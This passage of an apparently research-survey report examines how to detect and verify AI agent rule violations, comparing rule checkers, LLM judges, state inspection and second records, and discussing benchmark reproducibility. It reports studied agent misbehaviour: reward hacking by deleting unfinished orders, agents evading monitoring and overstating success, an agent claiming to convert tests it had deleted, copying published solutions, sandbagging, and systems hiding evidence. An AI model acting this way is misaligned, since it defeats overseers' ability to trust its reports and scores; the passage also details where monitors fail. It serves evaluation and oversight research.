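Once the developer knows the violation, the decisive step and the reason, each can call for a different fix. In the invented run, the options include:

| What to change | Example | What it would address |
|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | Let the order tool open only the current customer's orders | The privacy breach at action 3 |
| Prompt | Tell the agent to check the date of any policy | The outdated policy at action 2, if the agent complies |
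| Harness | Check each refund against the current policy before paying it | The wrong refund at action 4 |
| Training | Reward correct refunds on tasks that include outdated documents | The same mistake across many tasks |

Permissions are the most dependable fix for a forbidden action because they don't rely on the agent's judgement. HarnessAudit's results suggest that permissions need to cover individual records, since a permission for the whole tool would still have allowed action 3. Training affects the widest range of behavior, but the *RLVP* results showed that it has to reward finishing the task as well as penalize violations.

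A harness can also have a second model review irreversible actions. Canale and Soulis tested five such supervisors, which could replace one action per run without knowing whether the run would fail. The supervisors raised the success rate on the 62 failing runs by 31 to 46 points, and intervened unnecessarily in 1 to 8 of 25 runs that were going to succeed. GPT-6.1 Sol was less effective as a supervisor (+30.6 points) than when it diagnosed runs afterward (+45.2 points). As a supervisor, it often used its one replacement early to make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later.

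After any fix, the developer should rerun both the old and new versions several times. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from a random step without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

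## How reliably rule checkers and language models detect violations

The accuracy of a list of violations depends on the method that produced it. The violation rates from Procedure-Aware Evaluation, for example, depend on one LLM judge's labels. Two measures of how well a method works are sensitivity, the share of faulty runs that it flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of correct runs that it flags.

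### What a rule checker can decide

A rule checker is an ordinary program, so it always returns the same verdict on the same log, and anyone who disputes the verdict can read the rule behind it. It works well for questions such as whether one call came before another or whether a dose matches a table, but it finds only violations its designers wrote rules for.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a checker with eight rules on a simulated customer-support desk, where an agent must confirm that an order is eligible before refunding it. Mohammadi planted one error in each of 300 copies of correct runs. The checker caught every error of four types and none of the other two. In one missed type, the agent looked up the order twice and never read the refund policy, but no rule required reading it. In the other, the agent's reply contained an invented promise, which the checker missed because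 it doesn't read prose.

A rule for the missing step is easy to add. One that required the full sequence of calls flagged all 50 runs without the policy lookup. But when a language model acted as the agent, the same rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the other eight rules. Some of these may be real lapses and others harmless deviations from that sequence, and the rule's output doesn't show which are which.

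Benchmarks use LLM judges for much of what rule checkers can't check, such as the meaning of a sentence or unforeseen misconduct. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) compared judges with a two-rule checker at detecting reward hacking, or raising a score without doing the work it is supposed to measure. An agent had to reconcile orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of listed orders marked complete. It could inflate the score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. Honest mistakes could also leave the score too high, so a judge had to distinguish them from these exploits.

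| Method | Exploits caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-rule checker | 14 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 4 | 0 |

The checker did so well largely because its two rules match the definitions Kezendirane used to label the runs. A new prompt only made the small Llama model miss exploits instead of raising false alarms.

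Neither rule covered another exploit, in which the agent added orders from outside the task and completed them. Gemini usually described this action correctly but flagged none of 30 such runs, even when its prompt defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress. In a repeat test, Llama flagged all 25 exploit runs and none of 25 honest ones, but its explanations described actions that had not occurred.

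### Why a judge has to see the fault

Let V be the part of a run that a judge sees. If a fault leaves this part unchanged, then

V(faulty run) = V(correct run)

and the judge receives the same input in both cases. Apart from random variation, it must flag both runs equally often, and a more capable model would do no better. A careful agent would write the same report as the agent in the potassium case, so nobody can tell the two apart from the report alone.

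Sensitivity alone can hide a high false-positive rate. Mohammadi gave a 14-billion-parameter model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For the four types of error that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the correct originals just as often. An 8-billion-parameter model that was given every step had a sensitivity of 99%, but its verdicts were useless because it flagged 397 of all 400 runs.

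Paired discrimination corrects for this by comparing each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

Here n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ is the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and b₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the correct run. Suppose that in 60 pairs a judge flags only the faulty run 40 times, only the correct run 4 times, both runs 6 times and neither 10 times. Its sensitivity is 46/60, or 77%, but Δ is (40 − 4)/60 = 0.60 because it subtracts the 10 correct runs the judge flagged from the 46 faulty ones. Δ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags every run.

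A model must see a fault to detect it, but it may still miss a fault it can see. When Mohammadi showed the larger model every step but asked it only about the reply, Δ was 0.69 for errors that left the reply unchanged. Δ was 1.00 when Mohammadi told it to check each step. Even then, the model rarely compared the reply with the evidence. It caught an invented promise about a voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three invented promises in only 1 of 42 runs.

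### The clinical fault-injection study

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applies the same design to MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital record system. The benchmark has 300 tasks written by physicians and 785,207 records for 100 de-identified patients. Agents look up results, record measurements and order medicines, tests and referrals, with up to eight rounds per task. Only three of the original tasks require a medication order, so Ghafouri added 15 tasks on replacing potassium or magnesium.

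Two agents attempted each task twice, for a total of 1,260 runs. Ghafouri kept runs that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule checker, and wrote scripted runs where no suitable agent run existed. This gave 193 correct runs, 56 of them scripted. Ghafouri then copied these runs, making 416 versions with one planted error each and 60 with a harmless change, such as a different order of fields. If an error affected a value in the agent's final answer, Ghafouri changed the answer to match.

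Six open-weight language models judged each run without seeing its partner. The study varied the evidence and the instructions. The table gives average results when the judges had to check each step.

| What the judges saw | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The above and the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
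| The above and the system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The above and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Across all errors, Δ was 0.75 when the judge saw the full run and about zero when it saw only the final answer, even for errors that changed the answer. A judge that reads a potassium value of 3.1 can't tell whether it is right without seeing what the record system returned. With the same evidence, changing the instructions changed Δ by at most 0.10.

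Δ for individual judges ranged from 0.67 to 0.81. MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3 27B with medical training, scored 0.73, while Gemma 3 27B itself scored 0.81. MedGemma also missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine. Pooling all six judges raised Δ only to 0.85, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

### Which method misses which error

The next table shows the share of planted errors that each method detected. The judges had access to the full run, and the last column counts an error as detected if a majority of them flagged it.

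| Planted error | Runs | Benchmark's grader | Rule checker | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Order contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
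| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Action reported but not carried out | 60 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The benchmark's grader compares answers with a reference and checks the orders that the agent submitted. It therefore caught every planted error except the 38 skipped laboratory checks, all of which it accepted. The agent in the potassium case broke R1 in much the same way. The grader also needs reference answers, which don't exist for a new patient on a ward.

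The rule checker caught all the skipped checks because one of its rules requires the lookup. It missed every wrong code because each planted code was valid but referred to a different test, drug or referral. Judges caught nearly all of these because the codes in the order didn't match the names in the task.

Misreported values were the hardest violations for the judges to detect, even though the record they were given contained the correct value. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts and found nine that acknowledged the contradiction with the record. In those nine cases, the judges identified the fault but did not treat it as a reason to flag the run, as Gemini did in Kezendirane's test.

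Flagging a run when either the rule checker or a majority of judges finds a violation detects 97% of the errors. For seven of the eight error types, at least one of the two methods catches every error, so all the misses must be misreported values, roughly a dozen of the 60. A rule that compares every number in the report with the tool responses could probably catch more of them.

*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, combines the two methods in a similar way:

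verdict = M + (1 − M) × J

M is 1 if a mechanical check proves a violation, and J is 1 if the judge reports one. The judge can't erase a proven violation by missing it, but its false alarms still count. The judge must cite the call and the clause that the call violated, so a person can check each verdict against the log.

The 97% probably overstates what the combination would achieve in practice. The rule checker helped select the correct runs, so it could not raise a false alarm on any of them, and its real false-alarm rate is unknown. Planted errors may also be easier to detect than an agent's own. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged 44 of 50 runs in which a planted fault made the agent stop early, but only 6 of 13 in which an agent stopped early on its own.

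The grader passed 587 of Ghafouri's unmodified runs, and the checker flagged nine of these (1.5%). In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the result that justified the decision. Across all 1,260 runs, passed or failed, 25% broke at least one of the checker's rules.

### Why most warnings can be false

If violations are rare, even a good judge can raise more false alarms than true ones. The share of warnings that are real is

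p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of runs that contain a violation, s is the judge's sensitivity and f is its false-alarm rate. Ghafouri calculated that at p = 1%, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be real. The figure matches Gemma 3 27B, which caught 85% of the faulty runs, if it flagged five of the 193 correct ones (2.6%). Applied to 10,000 runs, these rates give the following numbers.

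| Runs with a violation | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 85 | 256 | 25% |
| 200 (2%) | 170 | 254 | 40% |
| 500 (5%) | 425 | 246 | 63% |

In the first row, the judge wrongly flags only a small share of the correct runs, but because there are 9,900 of them, three out of four flags are wrong. Deducting points automatically for each flag would therefore be unfair. The flags are still useful for choosing which runs to review, because a person could find 85 of the 100 violations by reading 341 runs instead of 10,000.

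Which judge is best also depends on how common violations are. Of the six judges, gpt-oss 20B had the second-lowest discrimination, 0.69, because it caught only 71% of the errors. But it flagged about 1% of correct runs, so if 1% of runs had violations, about 42% of its warnings would be correct.

These figures are rough because they depend on very few false alarms. Gemma's five false alarms in 193 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 6%, so between 13% and 44% of its warnings would be real at the 1% violation rate. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but that is still compatible with a rate of up to 3.6%. Evaluators need to test a judge on thousands of correct runs before relying on its warnings about rare violations.

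Violation rates of a few percent are realistic for serious misconduct. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely evaded monitoring in around 2% and severely misrepresented their success in around 2%, though some sessions may be counted in both groups. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, a judge flagged reward hacking in 24 of 500 successful runs (4.8%) on a benchmark of computer tasks. A judge with Gemma's false-alarm rate would flag about 13 of 500 runs even if none contained hacking, so a rate measured this way needs to be checked by hand.

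*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If judges don't improve at the same pace, a larger share of their warnings about these models will be false.

Investigators already depend on AI to read logs that are too long for people. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator, investigated a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence.

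OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* covers a study of AI auditors that check agent logs. GPT-5 caught about 98% of the reward hacking in the logs but missed some subtle cases. Auditors detected sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, 71% to 81% of the time, but all of those cases were synthetic. The article reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which left reviewers with a heavy load of warnings, only 40% of them correct.

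### Evidence from the log and from the environment

A log can be misleading if a tool's response is wrong. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), MedAgentBench's server returns "executed successfully" for an order but writes nothing to the patient record, and the grader relies on the transcript. Ghafouri's judges therefore assessed the orders that agents proposed, with no changed record to compare them against.

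In environments that do change, an evaluator can inspect the result directly. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) tested how much this adds by comparing two judges that used the same model and the same definitions of harm. One saw only the log, including the agent's final message. The other could not see the log but could inspect the environment with read-only tools. The table covers confirmed harms on which both judges gave a verdict.

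| Environment | Harms | Both judges | State judge only | Log judge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Web browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Desktop computer (OS-Harm) | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The log judge caught 60% of the harms, the state judge caught 78%, and at least one of the two caught 86%. The state judge's advantage was largest in the browser, where the log records a click but not its effect. Setia and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails a document to an internal group, as asked. The log looks routine, but the group's membership list includes an outside address.

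The state judge misses some violations too. It did not detect cases in which the agent complied with a harmful instruction without changing the environment. It also missed a deletion because, without a copy of the starting state, it couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. It can't check rules about the order of actions, such as R1.

Using both kinds of evidence increases the number of false alarms. On 86 harmless desktop runs, the log judge raised 6 false alarms and the state judge raised 14, so flagging a run when either judge does would produce between 14 and 20. Some of these may be correct, because people labelled the runs from the log and could have missed harm that was visible only in the environment.

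Giving one judge both kinds of evidence worked less well than combining two separate verdicts. On the desktop tasks, the judge with both kinds made 12.6 tool calls per run, compared with 24.1 for the state judge, and missed more harms. It seems to have relied on the log instead of checking the environment.

*REDAgentBench* (Chen et al., 2026) also compared reading transcripts with inspecting the environment, using 1,661 safety tests in simulated workspaces, email accounts, browsers, banks and file stores. Estimates of harm were 7.7 to 11.7 percentage points lower when based on the transcript. In *AJ-Bench*, which has 516 annotated runs, judges that could inspect the environment consistently outperformed those that could only read the transcript.

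The gap can be much larger if the judge is given only text. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a check of agents' written responses with a check of what happened in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Of 347 harms in the sandbox, 291 (84%) occurred in cases that had passed the text check. However, the model answered each case separately for the two checks, so some of the difference may come from changes in its behavior rather than from missing evidence.

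### An agent's written reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In Ghafouri's study, adding this reasoning to an otherwise complete run did not improve overall discrimination. For misreported values, it lowered Δ by 0.18, to 0.45, probably because the reasoning sometimes repeated the wrong value, which made the final answer look consistent.

Reasoning that mentions the right rule doesn't prove that the agent complied with it. Chen and colleagues found that in 17.9% of confirmed harmful actions, the agent had already stated the constraint that applied. In 5.5%, it had explicitly acknowledged that the action was still prohibited. In one setup in *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the model GLM-5.2 identified a concrete security risk in 92% of runs, yet the unsafe outcome occurred in 55%, so at least 47% of runs contained both.

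A model's failure to mention a violation in its written reasoning is also weak evidence that it followed the rules. Google reported in October 2026 that a training penalty on a model's written reasoning was associated with more shortcuts that the model did not mention. Someone reading that reasoning would have seen fewer admissions and might have concluded that the model was behaving better. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) also reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

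It is less clear how easily an agent's own account misleads a judge. Setia and colleagues kept the agent's harmful action the same and asked the agent for increasingly reassuring reports. The log judge caught 3 of 6 harms with a minimal report and 4 of 6 when the report added a summary and a statement of compliance. It caught only 1 of 6 when the task itself described the action as authorised, although a difference this small could be due to chance. The state judge, which never saw these texts, caught all 6 every time.

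Written reasons can still help a developer find out why an agent broke a rule, as they did for the emergencies in *AeroCopilotBench*, but a score deduction needs evidence of an action. *ScopeBench*, for example, counts any call that crosses a boundary as a violation, even if the call returns an error, but not an agent merely considering crossing one.

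## How an outsider can verify a score

Most people who read a benchmark score did not run the test and have only what the evaluator published. The evaluator is often the company that built the agent. An outsider can check the score by reapplying the published rules to the published logs, by replaying the logged actions in the same environment, or by running the model again. A score can pass one of these checks and fail another because they establish different things.

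### Re-scoring, replay and a fresh run

Re-scoring means running the rule checks again on the published logs. It requires the logs, the rules and the exact version of the evaluator, the program that computes a score from them. In the potassium case, an outsider would find the violations of R1 at action 3 and R2 at action 5, and confirm both deductions. Re-scoring exposes arithmetic mistakes and missing or unjustified deductions. But it doesn't check whether the log is accurate, and a faulty rule will produce the same unfair deduction again.

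In a replay, the outsider executes the logged calls in a new copy of the environment. If the potassium result is again 3.1 and the final database contains the same order, the logged responses are probably genuine. The outsider needs the original tasks, as they were when the agent ran, and the container image, which is a packaged copy of the software environment. If anything in the environment is random, the outsider also needs the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator.

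A replay cannot show whether the model chose the actions or a person typed them. It can also miss gaps in the log. If the harness had failed to log an earlier lookup of a potassium value, the replay would still match, because a lookup doesn't change the database.

In a fresh run, the outsider gives the tasks to the same model in the same harness and lets the model choose its own actions. Only a fresh run tests whether the agent can achieve the score again.

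| Check | What the outsider needs | What a match establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | Logs, rules, evaluator version | The score follows from the logs |
| Replay | Logs, frozen tasks, container image, seeds | The environment responds as the logs say |
| Fresh run | Frozen tasks, evaluator version, container image, seeds, harness, model version and settings | The agent can get a similar score again |

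Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of 100 tasks. Its developer runs every task three times and publishes only the best run for each. The chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, so the developer reports a score of about 88. Every published log is genuine, so re-scoring the logs gives the same score and replaying them gives matching results. But an outsider who runs the agent once per task will get about 50.

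Fresh runs rarely reproduce the reported score exactly, even when nobody has selected the results. In this example, the score of a single set of 100 runs has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 7. Chance could easily produce a gap of 10 points, but not one of 38. Before starting the runs, the outsider should decide how large a gap to accept.

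### Why hosted models defeat the fresh run

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users call it by name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, point out that providers silently redirect these names to different models. Two papers written six months apart may both report results for "gpt-4o" but have tested different models. If a new run gives a lower score, an outsider can't tell whether the original score was wrong or the model has changed. Re-scoring and replay still work because neither calls the model.

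Publishing the date of the run helps a little, because readers can compare it with the provider's list of changes, if there is one. Naming a dated version of the model is better, but outsiders still depend on the provider to keep that version available.

An outsider can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but the programs that run such models differ in details such as how they decide that a reply is finished. Moghadasi and Ghaderi warn that the same model can produce different trajectories under different programs, so evaluators need to name the program as well as the model.

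### How much benchmark papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two scores about ten points apart for the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which score to cite. The two evaluators had used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime.

They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on five fields. Each field received 1 if the paper and its public code disclosed the information, 0.5 if they disclosed part of it, and 0 if they disclosed none. Eight papers introduced agent benchmarks, and the other four introduced older tests in which a model answers questions or writes short programs.

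| Field | What a reader should find | Agent benchmarks | Older tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, set of tasks, evaluator version | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, container image | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | Model, run date, sampling settings, attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money spent | 0.00 | 0.50 |
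| Failures | Number of failures of each kind, by task | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean score | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers identified its container image by a hash of the contents. Several gave a tag, a label that someone can later attach to a different image. AgentBench scored highest among the agent papers (0.70), partly because it counts its failures by category. SWE-bench and GAIA, a test for general assistants, scored lowest (0.20).

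One person did the scoring in a single pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor might change two or three entries. If three entries for agent papers all moved by half a point in the same direction, the mean of 0.38 would change by only about 0.04.

The choice of papers is a more serious limit. The twelve are not a random sample, and the audit covers the papers that introduced each benchmark, not later papers that report results on it. The SWE-bench paper, for instance, predates most of the harnesses people now use with the benchmark. A low score also doesn't mean the experiment was careless, since the researchers may not have written the details down.

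None of the five fields requires action logs. A paper could therefore score 1.0 while giving outsiders what they need for a new run but no logs to re-score or replay.

Most of the missing details would take little work to provide. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote patches of about 30 lines for two open-source harnesses so that each run ends by saving a file that lists its settings. A leaderboard could require this file with every submission.

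### What re-reading runs has found

A score can pass all three checks and still be misleading. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-read 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks to see whether agents had earned their scores through the ability each benchmark was meant to test. On a science benchmark, for example, an agent might find the research paper behind a question and copy its solution. The evaluator would correctly accept the solution, and an agent in a fresh run might well find the same paper.

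A score counted as misleading only if there was evidence that the benchmark had left a shortcut open, that the shortcut affected the result, and that the evaluator gave credit for it. If an agent opened a hidden file but its answer didn't depend on the file, the run did not count as misleading. An LLM judge proposed each finding and had to cite the relevant log entries, submitted work and score record. Software then rejected any citation to an entry that didn't exist.

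On Frontier Science, 331 of 494 successful runs (67%) had a misleading score, mostly because the agent had copied a published solution. On AutoLab, 24 of 36 (67%) did. The rates for the other groups of runs were between 0% and 22%. For five of the benchmarks, Shao and colleagues picked runs that already looked suspicious, so those rates don't measure how common the problem is in general.

In five cases, the score could be compared with what the agent would have earned without the shortcut. The difference was between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.85, and the others averaged 0.40. The largest difference came from an empty submission that received full marks because of a fault in the evaluator, not misconduct by the agent.

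On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, the judge found 29 of the 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine ones, so the true share of copied solutions may be higher than reported. A false-alarm rate of 2 in 12 would be a serious problem on benchmarks where shortcuts are rare, but the judge flagged none of the 820 runs in the five groups with a rate of 0%, so it was evidently more accurate there.

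Because the runs had been kept in full, Shao and colleagues could look for problems that the benchmarks' designers had not anticipated, which they could not have done from the scores alone.

### Naming the records and who wrote them

An outsider can't tell from published logs whether a score is best-of-three. A developer who ran each task three times and discarded the worse runs could publish exactly the same logs as one who ran each task once and was lucky.

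In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao proposes that anyone who makes a claim about an agent should specify four things before an auditor reads any records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each of them, and the decision rule. The verdict is then "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". One proven exception contradicts a claim about every action, but supporting the claim also requires evidence that no action is missing from the records.

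The next table applies these four elements to the invented score of 88.

| Element | Entry for the score |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Benchmark version 2, evaluator version 14 |
| Actions and period | Every run started on the 100 tasks from 1 to 7 June, with one run per task |
| Records and writers | Action logs, written by the developer's harness; list of runs started, written by the benchmark's own server |
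| Decision rule | Supported if both records contain the same 100 runs and 88 pass; contradicted if the server lists extra runs or a different number pass; undecidable if either record is incomplete |

With this claim, the server's list would reveal the 200 discarded runs. This check works only if an agent can't attempt a task without contacting the server. Otherwise, a developer with a private copy of the tasks could run them many times offline and submit only the best results.

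Agent software rarely provides a second record of a run, written by something other than the harness. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in each one. They then altered one harness so that it left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed verification by a hash chain that the same harness kept.

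Records can also have unintended gaps. If a model sends several tool calls in one reply, the coding harness SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In tests with GPT-5.5, 19 of 28 SWE-agent records had such gaps. A replay would not reveal them because the rejected calls never reached the environment.

Reading the record more carefully doesn't solve the problem. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, then asked language models and people whether the records had been altered.

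| Reader | Altered records flagged | Original records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Checking the harness's record against a second record worked much better. The researchers' sandbox kept its own ledger of the messages between the harness and the model and of the programs that ran. The researchers compared the two records in both directions, using rules they had fixed before testing the method on a new set of runs. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

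The ledger is useful only if someone other than the harness's operator controls it. A model provider could do this, since its stored copies of the calls matched the ledger exactly. But if the score being checked is the provider's own, the benchmark's organisers or an outside evaluator would have to keep the second record.

A score that outsiders can reproduce still needs careful interpretation. Zhao reran a test of simple rules for spotting agents that have more permissions than they need. The test used no language model, and with every software version fixed, the output matched exactly. One set of rules had an overall F1 of 0.654, but its results on the six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. Flagging every agent would have scored 0.601, only 0.053 lower than the rules' overall score.

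### Leaderboards and tools for reading logs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard supports two of the three checks. Besides linking to the logs, its *AgentHarm Benchmark* page marks every entry as reproduced by the leaderboard's team. Most entries also name a dated version of the model. However, each entry is based on one run, so readers can't see how much the score varies. More runs would have been affordable for most of the models, as the listed costs range from $0.11 to $70.10 per run.

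Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, makes Docent, a tool for searching and analysing logs that are too long to read in full. Zhang used it in the study of 8,600 coding sessions. Each judge followed a written rubric that defined the behaviour, set out a decision procedure and gave worked examples, and each marked which cases were close calls. Published examples link to the full transcript, so a reader who doubts a verdict can check what the agent did. In one example, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't convert.

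That study's rates of about 2% for severe misconduct come from a public collection of sessions. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% for evading monitoring and 0.1% for overstating success. Someone who saw only a combined figure would not know that the problem was concentrated in the public collection.

### Secrecy and openness

Evaluators have good reasons not to publish everything. The log of a successful run often contains the solution, which later models could find online or learn in training. The Frontier Science results suggest that agents will use published solutions when they can find them. Logs of real work can also contain private data, such as patient records, or a company's trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors.

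Held-out tasks help prevent answers from leaking. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the industry consortium MLCommons administers its AILuminate benchmark privately and keeps reserve sets of prompts so that it can rotate them. MINT Research also quotes Google DeepMind researchers on an evaluation in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests run by governments.

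Keeping a test hidden prevents the public from re-scoring it. Benchmark designers can partly address this by publishing the full logs of retired tasks while keeping the current ones hidden. They can also compare an agent's scores on public and hidden tasks of similar difficulty. A much higher score on the public tasks would suggest that the answers had leaked.

For private data, Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed to apply the decision rule, with limits on who can read it and how long it is kept. In the potassium case, an auditor needs to know that the result and the order belong to the same patient, but a code can replace the patient's name.

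Trade secrets are harder to remove from a log, so the usual solution is to give selected outsiders controlled access to the evidence and let them publish their conclusions. In July 2026, METR outlined what outside researchers should investigate after an AI agent acts against its developer's intentions, what access they might need and how they should share their findings. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR is to publish the results of its risk assessments.

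OpenAI agreed to two trials of this kind in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months examining models during training, testing and internal use. These projects cover much more than benchmark scores, but assessors with such access could also re-score private logs.

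The value of such a review depends on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the METR reviewers did not change their conclusions. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, before the new access began, so they could assess the report's reasoning but not check it against the underlying records. Apollo Research has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which will help readers judge how much its assessors could see.

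Access also helps little if the evidence has not survived. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems are beginning to cover up evidence of misbehavior. It argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure. The same month, it reported that a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found several new vulnerabilities.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on auditors' private judgement. Cotra argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is still young, and that companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers cannot help develop better standards.

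Outsiders can rely more on an assessor's report when a benchmark has written rules, because the assessor can answer a precise question, such as whether 88 of 100 logs pass under a particular version of the evaluator. They can rely on it less when the verdicts depend on an LLM judge or expert opinion, since they then need to see the evidence to know whether they would agree. Even when the logs must stay private, the people who ran the evaluation can usually publish the rules, the evaluator's code and a redacted list of deductions. Assessors can then state which deductions they checked against the logs and which they could not confirm.

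## Action records in tests for industrial control

Industrial plants already have much of what an auditable test needs, including written procedures, limits on who may change what, and automatic equipment records. But tests of AI models for plants have commonly measured whether a model can identify a fault or explain a sensor reading, and a model can do both and still take the wrong action.

### Why a correct diagnosis is not enough

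In a chemical plant, automatic controllers keep each temperature, pressure and liquid level near a target value, or setpoint. If a value drifts too far, an alarm alerts the operators, who follow written operating procedures to correct the problem. If the value reaches a dangerous limit, an automatic protection called an interlock forces equipment into a predefined state, whatever the operators or an agent have requested. This often stops the plant. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates an acetone plant with 11 interlocks. One cuts off the feed, the heating and the steam if pressure in the distillation column reaches 1.35 bar.

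An agent in such a plant does part of the operators' job and has to find a response before an interlock trips. A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a good response. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas et al., 2026) gives the example of a heat-producing reactor that loses its cooling. A model may identify the fault and then recommend a step that exceeds its authority, relies on a suspect flow reading or comes after the reactor has crossed a safety limit. A model that doesn't know the cause can still respond well by holding the plant steady, checking a reading or handing the decision to a person.

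An action can also be worse than doing nothing. In one *OperAItor* scenario, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column has a leak. An agent running on GPT-5 nano lowered the setpoint for the drum's level. The command was valid and within the permitted range, but it made the controller withdraw even more liquid. An interlock stopped the plant about 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes when no agent intervened.

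### The action record and its gates

*ADMITBench*, published in August 2026, is a method for judging a model's proposals before anyone carries them out. Two of its four authors work at Refiant, Inc., and the other two, Vyas and Mercangöz, work at Imperial College London. The software evaluates an action record containing eight kinds of information. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Invented entry |
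|---|---|
| Proposed action | Cut the steam to the column by 20% |
| Diagnosis | The condenser has lost its cooling |
| Evidence and its source | Column pressure, sensor P-7, 14:02 |
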